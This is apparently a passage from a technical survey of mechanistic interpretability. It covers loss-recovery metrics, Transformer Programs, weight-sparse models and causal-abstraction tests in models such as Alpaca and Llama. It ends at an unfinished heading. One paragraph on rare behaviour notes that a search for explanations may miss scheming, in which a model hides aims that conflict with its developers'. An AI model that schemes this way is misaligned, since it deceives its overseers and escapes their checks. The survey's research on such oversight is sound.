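In language models, most of the reduction in loss comes from simple patterns such as common words and basic grammar. Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris (2023) note in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's reduction in loss. An explanation could therefore recover a high share of GPT-4's loss without covering anything GPT-4 can do that GPT-2 small can't.

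Greenblatt proposes converting the loss into training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Researchers would measure the loss when the explanation replaces the model, then work out how much compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. In an invented example that follows a realistic pattern, predicting each token from its overall frequency gives a loss of 7, the full model has a loss of 2, and the part of the loss above a floor of 1.7 grows by about 41 percent for every tenfold cut in compute.

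| Training compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.00 | 100% |
| One tenth | 2.12 | 97.5% |
| One hundredth | 2.30 | 94% |
| One thousandth | 2.55 | 89% |

In this example, an explanation that recovers 89 percent of the loss performs only as well as a model trained with a thousandth of the compute. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98 percent would perform about as well as GPT-3.5, and concluded that an explanation of a whole large model needs to recover about 99 percent.

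Nanda doubted that explanations need to reach this level. He expected models to contain many dull heuristics that interact in complicated ways, which would make 99 percent extremely hard to reach. Some of the missing loss may also come from the test rather than the explanation, since replacing part of a model can disrupt the rest. He also thought that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 lies mostly in a few crucial places, so an explanation could cover those while missing much else. Greenblatt agreed that this was possible but replied that you couldn't tell from the overall score.

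One way to test an explanation of a model is to use tasks on which that model does much better than a weaker one. Greenblatt's example is a set of programming problems, of which GPT-4 solves about 50 percent and GPT-3.5 about 20 percent. An explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40 percent would have to include some of what makes GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5. He expected reaching 40 percent to be about as hard as recovering 98 percent of the loss on ordinary text, because solving the problems uses so much of the model.

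Neither the conversion to compute nor harder tasks would reveal very rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million tokens, and the explanation is wrong by 10 units of loss each time. The average loss changes by 0.00001, or 0.0002 percent of the gap in the example above. A comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* raises the same problem for ARC's plan. A search for explanations of good performance need not explain scheming, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers', if the scheming does not affect performance.

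## Models trained so that their computation reads as a program

Finding a program in a trained network is hard partly because ordinary training puts no limits on how the network stores and combines information. Some researchers impose limits from the start so that the trained network is easier to turn into code. In the strictest designs, the code gives the same output as the network on every input, including those the network gets wrong. But the limits may make the network worse at its task, and the code may still be hard to follow.

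### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, redesigned the transformer so that software can convert it exactly into Python. They made three main changes:

- Each component writes its output to its own part of the residual vector, instead of adding it to a shared one. Most of the resulting variables have a fixed number of possible values, k.
- For each value of the variable it uses as a query, an attention head learns one key value to look for. It copies from the nearest position with that value, or from the first position if there is no match. Other heads count matching positions.
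- Each MLP reads two variables and outputs a third, so a lookup table describes it completely. If both inputs have k possible values, the table has k² entries.

Training usually adjusts numbers in small steps, but these networks have to choose between options, such as which variable a head reads. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained the probability of each option and gradually pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1. After training, their software keeps the most likely options and writes the network out as Python.

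In one test task, the network reads a sequence of letters and numbers, such as a1b2b2a, and outputs the number that followed the final letter when that letter appeared earlier, here 1. A network with two layers and one head per layer got every test sequence right. At each position, the first head stores the previous token. The second head attends to a number whose stored letter matches the current one, much as in the two-line copying program.

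The Python code, however, describes the first step as a list of positions: position 4 reads position 3, position 5 reads position 4, and so on. Position 9, the last, reads position 0 instead of position 8. This causes no errors, because position 9 always holds the final letter and only numbers need a stored letter. The code describes this network exactly, but it has no entry for position 10, so it makes no prediction for longer inputs.

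### Accuracy and length on algorithmic tasks

The next table shows the best Transformer Program for each of seven tasks. Inputs had at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. Accuracy is the share of correct output tokens, and the line counts are for code after the software shortened it.

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 160 |
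| Count how many tokens occur equally often | 98.4% | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 733 |

By construction, a program describes the whole of each of these networks. But the programs are long for such small tasks, at hundreds of lines, and some of the code is a collection of heuristics. In a sorting program of about 300 lines, one attention head attends to a 1 when the network is filling an early position and to a 4 when filling a later one. Each function is easy to read, but together they don't form a recognisable sorting algorithm.

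Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks. The gap grew when Friedman and colleagues raised both the maximum length and the number of different tokens to 16, and it exceeded 50 percentage points in the worst case.

The restrictions are not the only reason for the gap. In simplified notation, a program that reverses strings of any length needs only three lines:

```
length = aggregate(select(tokens, end_marker, ==), positions)
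target = length - positions
output = aggregate(select(positions, target, ==), tokens)
```

A Transformer Program can express this, but training from random starting weights didn't find it. The two-layer networks got about 24 percent of tokens right at length 16. Friedman and colleagues then set the attention heads and the MLP's choice of inputs by hand to match the program, and trained the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9 percent, and the third reached 81 percent. When they started either part of the second head from random weights instead, accuracy was about 40 percent or lower. So even when the architecture can represent a short program, training may settle on a longer, less accurate one.

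### Accuracy on natural language

Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs to label the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. The programs scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed names and false alarms. An ordinary transformer scored 70.5, and a baseline that gives each word its most common label scored 66.2.

On four tasks that required classifying text, the results were close:

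| Task | Word counts only | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| News topic | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

Most of these tasks are a weak test of computation, because a method that counts words and ignores their order does almost as well. The exception is classifying questions, where the ordinary transformer improved most on word counts and scored three points higher than the Transformer Program. All the models were small networks with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each trained on one task, rather than pretrained language models.

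The code for language also has Wentworth's problem of missing labels. The name-labelling program represents each word with four variables, each with 32 possible values. One value covers "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", among other words. The program is more likely to label a word "location" if it follows one of these, which makes sense after "at" or "In". But the group has no obvious name, so a reader has to guess its meaning from the words in it. For more complex tasks, Friedman and colleagues suggest reading a program as a collection of separate features rather than as one algorithm.

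### Successors to Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, changed the training method so that unlikely options drop to exactly zero. They also let heads mix the one-key rule with graded scores and gave the counting heads information about position. They compared the result with their own runs of the original method:

| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, adaptive | Lines, original | Lines, adaptive |
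|---|---|---|---|---|
| List tokens by frequency | 76.4% | 80.8% | 1,334 | 894 |
| Count how many tokens occur equally often | 66.8% | 91.8% | 586 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.98% | 99.86% | 945 | 895 |
| Type of question | 84.2% | 83.6% | 5,520 | 827 |

The improvement in the second row is doubtful, because Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4 percent for the original method, which is better than the new method's result. The clearest gain is that the programs are shorter, especially for classifying questions. On names, the new programs had 916 lines and an F1 score of 75.1, while the old ones had 991 lines and scored 75.8.

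A shorter program isn't always easier to read. Friedman and colleagues had left out graded scores because the reader must then know how a head ranks every possible key, instead of which single key it selects. A line count may not capture that difference. Longer inputs also remained difficult. With 16 different tokens and a maximum length of 16, the adaptive programs reversed strings with 59 percent accuracy and sorted them with 88 percent accuracy.

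The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Weights to Code*, uses numbers as its variables. Each head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. After training, software checks whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back or copies the largest or smallest number nearby. It then searches for a formula that fits each MLP. Because the formulas are fitted, the program may differ slightly from the network, so its faithfulness again needs testing.

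One network learned to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits was 1. After merging two identical copies of the previous bit, its code is:

```
v = (previous - 0.41) * (current - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56 * v + 0.17 * current + 0.17 * previous
```

Multiplying this out and rounding gives current + previous − 2 · current · previous, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A reader would probably not see this in the raw code, but algebra software can simplify the expression automatically.

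The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS, the earlier method for recurrent networks. Two of the four failures scored 98 and 99 percent, but the program for a task based on magnetism scored only 2 percent. Unlike MIPS, the new method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so these success rates don't apply to algorithmic tasks in general.

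Zhang and colleagues also showed that the architecture affects which algorithm a network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, a network with MLPs calculated previous + max(0, current − previous). When they removed the MLPs, an attention head selected the larger number directly. Both programs are correct, so a program from a restricted network doesn't show how an ordinary transformer performs the same task.

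### Language models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI imposed a looser restriction that allows a network to learn general text prediction. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, most of it following realistic patterns and some of it deliberately simple. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At most about a quarter of the internal values could be nonzero at once.

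Because the weights are sparse, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. The models also have a full table of scores for how likely each token is to follow another. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this table has about 4.2 million entries. It stores common pairs so that the sparse weights don't need to store them.

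Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 tasks in which the next token is one of two options, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that had an average loss of 0.15 when the output of every component outside it was replaced with its average value. That loss is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in equally good text predictors that were dense, meaning their weights were not restricted. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

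They then spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

### Closing a quote

The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node here is a single neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes information. In code, the circuit does roughly this:

```
is_quote = 1 if token is (" or (' else 0
kind     = 1 if token is (" else -1 if token is (' else 0
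signal   = aggregate(select(is_quote, 1, ==), kind)
output   = ") if signal > 0 else ')
```

Two neurons in the first MLP compute `is_quote` and `kind`. A later attention head uses `is_quote` to find the opening quote and copies `kind` from it. In `print("hello`, the head finds `("`, copies a positive value and raises the score of `")`. If the opening token is `('` instead, the copied value is negative.

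The head's query is almost the same at every position, so Gao and colleagues tested whether it could be treated as a constant. Replacing it with a constant raised the loss on general Python code by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that the two neurons and the head's two channels have to the rest of the network. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout general Python code, but others don't. The four lines are therefore a hypothesis about closing quotes, and may leave out other things the same components do.

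### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

In the bracket circuit, the token for an opening bracket activates three channels. An attention head in layer 2 computes the average described earlier by summing these channels and averaging the result over the text so far. A head in layer 4 then compares the average with a threshold.

This second head can attend to a "sink", a fixed score that competes with the tokens but supplies no information. When a single token competes with the sink, it gets less than 1 percent of the attention if its score is 5 points lower than the sink's, and more than 99 percent if it is 5 points higher. A small change in the average can therefore switch the head on or off, which lets softmax attention carry out an if-statement.

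The average falls as a list gets longer, and Gao and colleagues used this to predict the failure on long lists described earlier. In the full sparse model, the errors closely followed the size of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, although nobody had used their weights to predict it.

The published diagram of this circuit shows 7 nodes and 4 connections, but its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. To get a clean description, the researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two values to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

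### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` started as a set or as a string, because later code uses `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string. One attention head copies the name `current` to the token that gives its initial value, either `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, another head attends to the position where the name was copied and copies the type from there.

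This is the two-line copying program in a different setting. Gao and colleagues are less certain about this circuit, which they describe as only partly interpretable.

### What the readability costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the hardware for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose hardware. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

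One of the researchers writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that they accept the downside of having to train a new model because doing so makes the circuits clean.

Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. But in the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues still describe keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

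Others have trained models with more nonzero weights, but with a much looser limit on the share of weights that can be nonzero. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses transformers with 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Setting 75 percent of the weights to zero leaves about 104 million nonzero. Even in its sparsest models, 10 percent of the weights are nonzero, which is 100 times the share in the sparsest models for Python.

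And sparsity may not be enough for harder behaviour, which Gao and colleagues accept might have no simple description.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

The search for a circuit selects for components that solve the task together, even if the full model doesn't rely on their method. Like any ablation, removing the circuit shows that its components matter but not how they work.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Replacing supposedly irrelevant components with values from random text degraded the circuits much more than replacing them with averages. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the study's main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. Small size alone doesn't show that a circuit is faithful, but the bracket circuit has some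 further support because it predicted new mistakes in the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of circuits, without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote Python functions intended to identify those places, for example by checking whether the previous token is a quote and the current one is a word.

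To test a function, they restored the weight only where the function returned "true", then only where it returned "false". To pass, the function must recover at least 75 percent of the effect of removing the weight in the first case and at most 25 percent in the second. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, a function would pass if restoring the weight at the "true" positions lowered the loss to 2.002 (80 percent recovered) and restoring it at the "false" positions lowered the loss only to 2.009 (10 percent recovered). A function also fails if it returns "true" at more than half of all positions, since it would then give little information about the weight.

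The next table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights in each sample for which a function reliably passed on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small pretrained language model | 0.4% |

This is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to describe, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. The functions also predict when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so they could not replace the weight in the model.

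### Whether ordinary models use the same motifs

Readable models would be more useful if ordinary models contained the same motifs, or recurring patterns of computation. Gao and colleagues suggest training a series of sparse models, up to the level of GPT-3, to learn which motifs to look for in larger dense models. They think it's plausible that the two share motifs, and offer some early evidence.

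Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models that started from different random weights. This is weak evidence about mechanisms, because some tokens are harder for any model to predict. The shared failure on long lists is more specific evidence, because dense models would fail this way if they also averaged over brackets. But other mechanisms could cause it too, such as a signal that fades as the text gets longer.

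The most direct evidence comes from "bridges", which translate between the internal values of a dense model and those of a sparse one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with its bridges, so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions as the dense model. They then gave the models a string that opened with a double quote and moved the sparse model's quote channel towards its value for a single quote. When they used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

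In a second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines starting with `while` from those starting with `return`. The dense model became more likely to output a colon, as it should after `while True`, but the effect was weaker.

These tests suggest that the dense model represents the type of quote and uses it to choose the closing token. They don't show that the dense model finds the type with two neurons and one attention head. The training also pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, so some similarity was built in. The researchers tested only two hand-picked channels.

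*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) indicates that making a model sparse can change how it works. The researchers trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, then compared its most important attention heads before and after on two tasks, one of which was completing a sentence with the right person's name. The overlap was limited, though reliably above chance. They conclude that the sparse model partly reorganises the computation instead of keeping a trimmed version of the original circuit.

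A diagram of a sparse model's circuits therefore can't be used as a diagram of the dense model's circuits. The two models could still share an algorithm, because different circuits can carry out the same program, as Huang and colleagues found in small networks.

Ordinary models may also be easier to interpret than the sparse approach assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's internal values as a small number of active features. If so, researchers could look for motifs in the original model without training a substitute. However, the connections between a small number of active neurons can still be complicated, whereas weight sparsity makes connections simpler.

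The copying pattern in the variable-tracking circuit is the motif with the strongest support in both sparse and dense models. But researchers had already found it in ordinary language models as induction heads, so the sparse model confirmed a known pattern. A stronger test would take a mechanism first discovered in a sparse model, such as the averaging of brackets, and change the corresponding signal in a separately trained dense model. If the dense model averages in the same way, raising the signal should make it close a long nested list correctly again.

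## Algorithms tested inside pretrained language models, one behaviour at a time

Researchers can also test short algorithms in ordinary language models, without first training a more readable model. They have done this in models of up to 405 billion parameters. The results provide evidence on whether a single behaviour is a short program, but almost none on whether a whole model is.

### How a test of causal abstraction works

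Researchers test an algorithm with interchange interventions, in five steps:

1. Write an algorithm that performs the task and has at least one intermediate variable.
2. Choose a variable and a place where the model might hold its value, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer.
3. Run both the algorithm and the model on two inputs, a base and a source.
4. In each of them, replace the value from the base run with the value from the source run, then let the base run continue.
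5. Compare the model's output with the algorithm's.

The share of swaps on which the two outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces the idea to work, older than its use on neural networks, on when a simple causal model is consistent with a more detailed one. In that work's example, total cholesterol seemed both to raise and to lower the risk of heart disease, because two kinds of cholesterol have different effects. Total cholesterol is a bad variable for a simplified model, since changing it has no single effect. Likewise, setting a variable in an algorithm to a given value must have the predicted effect, whichever input the value came from.

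### Checking a price in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, then gave a price. One algorithm for the task checks each bound separately:

```
above  = price >= lower
below  = price <= upper
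answer = "Yes" if above and below else "No"
```

Here is one swap of the variable `above`:

| Run | Lower | Upper | Price | `above` | `below` | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.00 | 6.00 | 1.50 | false | true | No |
| Source | 3.00 | 8.00 | 9.00 | true | false | No |
| Base with the source's `above` | 2.00 | 6.00 | 1.50 | true | true | Yes |

The algorithm predicts "Yes", although the right answer to both prompts is "No". Copying Alpaca's finished answer from one run to the other could not produce this result.

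Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The first tracks only `above` and leaves the rest of the calculation to the output step. The second tracks both checks. The third calculates the midpoint of the range and tests whether the price is within half the range's width of it. The fourth passes on the whole range as a single variable. Under the third algorithm, swapping the midpoint in the example above replaces 4.00 with 5.50. The price is then 4.00 from the midpoint, more than the half-width of 2.00, so the prediction is "No". The fourth algorithm also predicts "No", because 1.50 is outside the source's range.

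A variable rarely occupies a single entry of the 4,096-number residual vector, so Wu and colleagues trained a rotation of the vector to give each variable its own block of the rotated coordinates. Training adjusted the rotation and the block size so that swapping the block had the predicted effect as often as possible. They trained separately for each algorithm, at several layers and tokens. The table gives each algorithm's best score and its approximate score with a random rotation.

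| Algorithm | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Check both bounds | 86% | 50% |
| Compare with the midpoint | 70% | 60% |
| Pass on the whole range | 72% | 60% |

Alpaca gave the right answer 85 percent of the time. The algorithms always give the right answer, so even one that correctly describes Alpaca would be unlikely to score much above 85 percent. Both algorithms that check bounds reached that level. The other two got less than halfway from their random baseline to 85 percent. Wu and colleagues rejected one of these two even though it scored 72 percent.

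The rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so training might create a match that isn't present in the model's computation. To test this, Wu and colleagues repeated the search in a network of the same design with random weights. Scores reached up to 69 percent, about what always giving the most common answer would achieve, but fell to zero when they changed the prompts. In Alpaca, by contrast, a rotation trained on prompts with the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 95 percent on the range 2.51 to 5.51. Scores were 83 percent when they added irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

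Even a perfect score would not rule out other algorithms, as the two ways of adding three numbers showed. A low score is also weak evidence that no algorithm exists, because the search covers only rotated blocks and the algorithms someone thought to test.

### Looking up what a character believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues tested a longer algorithm in larger models. The models read stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The task is to state what Carla believes the cup contains.

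According to their hypothesis, the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance, then looks up the answer by number. In simplified form:

```
drink_number = {(1, 1): 1, (2, 2): 2}
n      = drink_number[character_number, container_number]
answer = drinks[n]
```

At each drink's position in the text, the model stores the numbers of the drink, its character and its container. When the model reads the question, it finds the drink whose character and container numbers match, and retrieves that drink's number (line 2). It then uses that number to fetch the drink's name (line 3). Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

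To test line 3, they used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the residual vector at the last token of this run into the first run, where the answer was coffee. If the vector holds the number 1, the model should output the first drink of the first story, beer. If the vector already holds the drink's name, the model should output tea.

In Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer "beer", and swaps after layer 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 test cases. The "beer" answers are strong evidence for the numbering, because beer is not the right answer to either question. The swaps gave matching results in Llama-3.1-405B and in Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba.

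However, the algorithm is incomplete. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the three models usually give the right answer, "unknown", but the published pseudocode has no branch for this case. It covers numbers that match the first or second drink, and gives no output if they match neither.

Prakash and colleagues also added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". They found evidence of a further lookback, which lets the model use what Carla knows when the question is about Bob. With only two characters, they could not establish what information this step retrieves. Stories with three characters might have made this clear, but none of the three models could reliably answer questions about who sees whom in them.

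They repeated some of the tests on BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories. Llama-3-70B again seemed to hold the number of the answer at nearly the same layers, but in different directions of the residual stream. The algorithm therefore carried over to the new stories, but its variables had to be mapped to different internal values in the model.

### Filtering a list

In Python, one line picks the items in a list that meet a condition:

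```
selected = [item for item in items if matches(item, category)]
```

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found attention heads that do something similar, mainly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When a prompt gives a list and then asks for the fruit, these heads' query vectors at the last tokens represent the condition "is a fruit". Each item's key vector represents what the item is, so the heads attend to the items that meet the condition.

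The test moves query vectors from one prompt to another. Suppose one prompt asks for the fruit in its list, and another asks for the vehicle in a different list that also contains a fruit. Given the first prompt's query vectors, the model should choose the fruit from the second list. Sen Sharma and colleagues selected 79 heads, less than 2 percent of the model's total, and swapped their query vectors. The predicted item became the model's top choice from the list in 86 percent of cases, compared with none when they used 79 random heads.

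They had chosen the heads using categories of objects, then tried the same heads on other conditions:

| Condition | Predicted item chosen |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

So `matches` works for the meanings of words but not their sounds. The heads can also combine conditions. When Sen Sharma and colleagues added the query vectors for "fruit" and "vehicle", the model treated the sum as "fruit or vehicle" in 65 percent of cases.

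Ablation confirmed that the model needs these heads to select an item. Blocking the last token from reading the list through them cut accuracy from 100 percent to 22.5 percent, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6 percent. Disabling the heads that the researchers found for counting the fruits and for checking whether there are any lowered accuracy only to 90 and 99 percent, respectively. The model therefore seems to have other ways of doing these two tasks, although a Python programmer might use the same filter for them.

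The order of the prompt matters even more. If the question comes before the list, swapping the query vectors has almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model then checks each item while reading it and marks the ones that match:

```
flag[i] = matches(items[i], category)   # while reading item i
answer  = the item whose flag is set
```

To test this, they replaced the internal values of every item with values from prompts about other categories, arranged so that exactly one item carried a mark. At the same time, they transferred the condition from another prompt to the last tokens. The model chose the marked item, even though it met neither the transferred condition nor the one in the original prompt. When the question came after the list, the mark had little influence.

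Moving one sentence thus changes which program describes the model, although a person would call both versions the same task. Both programs also rely on `matches`, which nobody has written out, so the model's weights still determine whether a peach counts as a fruit.

### Three ways to retrieve a name

Lookback by number works in stories with two or three characters. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested what happens with as many as 20, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves.

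The researchers considered three mechanisms and designed pairs of prompts so that each mechanism would give a different answer after a swap. The source prompt reorders the list above and changes some of its pairs: Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea. It asks what Ann loves. The researchers took the vector at the source prompt's last token and put it into the run on the original prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer.

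| Mechanism | What the vector carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "The pair with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | "The word pie, wherever it is" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful, even though it seems to need the answer in advance, because attention only works backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so the position of "Tim" can't store what Tim loves. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model needs another way to get from "tea" to "Tim", such as a pointer to the earlier word.

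To check that the vector held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source prompt whose answer, "cod", was absent from the original list. A pointer to "cod" would have no target in that list, and as expected, the model did not output "cod". When they made the swap one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did output "cod".

With 20 pairs, the positional mechanism controlled the answer near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and many others came from pairs close to the predicted one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in one formula. If the positional mechanism points to pair p, the lexical to pair l and the reflexive to pair r, the score of pair i is

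w_pos · N(i; p, σ_p²) + w_lex[l] · (1 if i = l, else 0) + w_ref[r] · (1 if i = r, else 0).

N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ_p depends on p. For 20 pairs, the formula has 44 fitted numbers: one weight for position, 20 for each of the other two mechanisms, and three that set the width. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The next table shows how closely different versions of the formula matched the probabilities from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on a scale where 1 means identical.

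| Version | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position pointing to exactly one pair | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every pair | 0.50 |
| Position alone, pointing to exactly one pair | 0.44 |

Predicting from position alone does worse than assigning equal probabilities because it puts all the probability on one answer, which is often wrong. Earlier researchers had treated position as the main mechanism, mostly based on evidence from short lists.

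The 0.95 figure applies to probabilities that were each averaged over 150 swaps, and only to the choice among the 20 pairs, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95 percent of individual answers. The balance between the mechanisms also shifts when other text separates the pairs. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first pair, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. So one set of weights would not describe both short and long prompts.

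### Different algorithms for different inputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues add several mechanisms together on every input. Another option is to divide the inputs among several algorithms.

In an early step in this direction, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tested an algorithm for judging how two sentences are logically related and found that it described the networks only partly. The researchers took 1,000 examples and linked two of them if swaps in both directions gave the output the algorithm predicted. They then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. The algorithm passes every swap within such a group, so the group's size shows how much of the task the algorithm covers.

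*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) extends this to several algorithms. Suppose, as an invented example, that one algorithm passes the swaps on 50 of 100 inputs and another passes on 30 of the rest. The combined hypothesis uses each algorithm on the inputs where it works. For the last 20, it has no intermediate variables and makes no claim about how the network gets its answer, so it can't be wrong about those inputs but doesn't explain them either. The researchers therefore measure the strength of a hypothesis by how many inputs it assigns to an algorithm with intermediate steps. On arithmetic and logic tasks in GPT-2 small, combined algorithms covered more inputs than single ones at every level of faithfulness.

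Combining algorithms also makes it easier to fit a hypothesis to the results. The rule that assigns inputs to algorithms is part of the program, so its length should count toward the program's length, and researchers need to test the rule on inputs they didn't use to choose it.

### An algorithm that failed after three extra words

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for such sentences in GPT-2 small. It became one of the best-known circuits in a language model, partly because it seemed to carry out a simple algorithm:

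```
names  = all names in the text so far
names  = those that occur only once
output = the name that remains
```

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) added "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm removes both and leaves no answer. In a longer version, Mary's name occurs three times. The next table shows how strongly the full model and the circuit preferred "Mary" to "John". The percentages are converted from average differences between the two names' scores.

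| Sentence | Algorithm's output | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mary | 97% | 96% |
| Mary named twice | None | 89% | 94% |
| Mary named three times | None | 77% | 96% |

The model still scores the right name higher, but by a smaller margin with each repetition. The circuit hardly changes, and it outperforms the model it is meant to explain on the new sentences.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits, which is to replace everything outside the circuit with average values. In the original sentences only John's name repeats, so the circuit's connections to the heads that detect repetition start from the second "John". The new sentences repeat Mary's name too, but the test removed that information. The circuit suppressed "John" every time because "John" was the only repeated name it could still detect.

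Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits again, using the new sentences. The model reused all 26 components of the original circuit and needed only 10 more connections for each extra mention of Mary. One attention head strongly favours whichever name comes first in the text, and the model does better when that name is Mary. But they did not fully work out how the model selects which repeated name to suppress.

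The list of components held up well on new sentences, but the three-line algorithm did not. The algorithm was precise enough that three extra words could show it didn't describe how the model handles the task in general. It may still be correct for sentences in which only one name repeats.

### Which tasks pretrained models find hard

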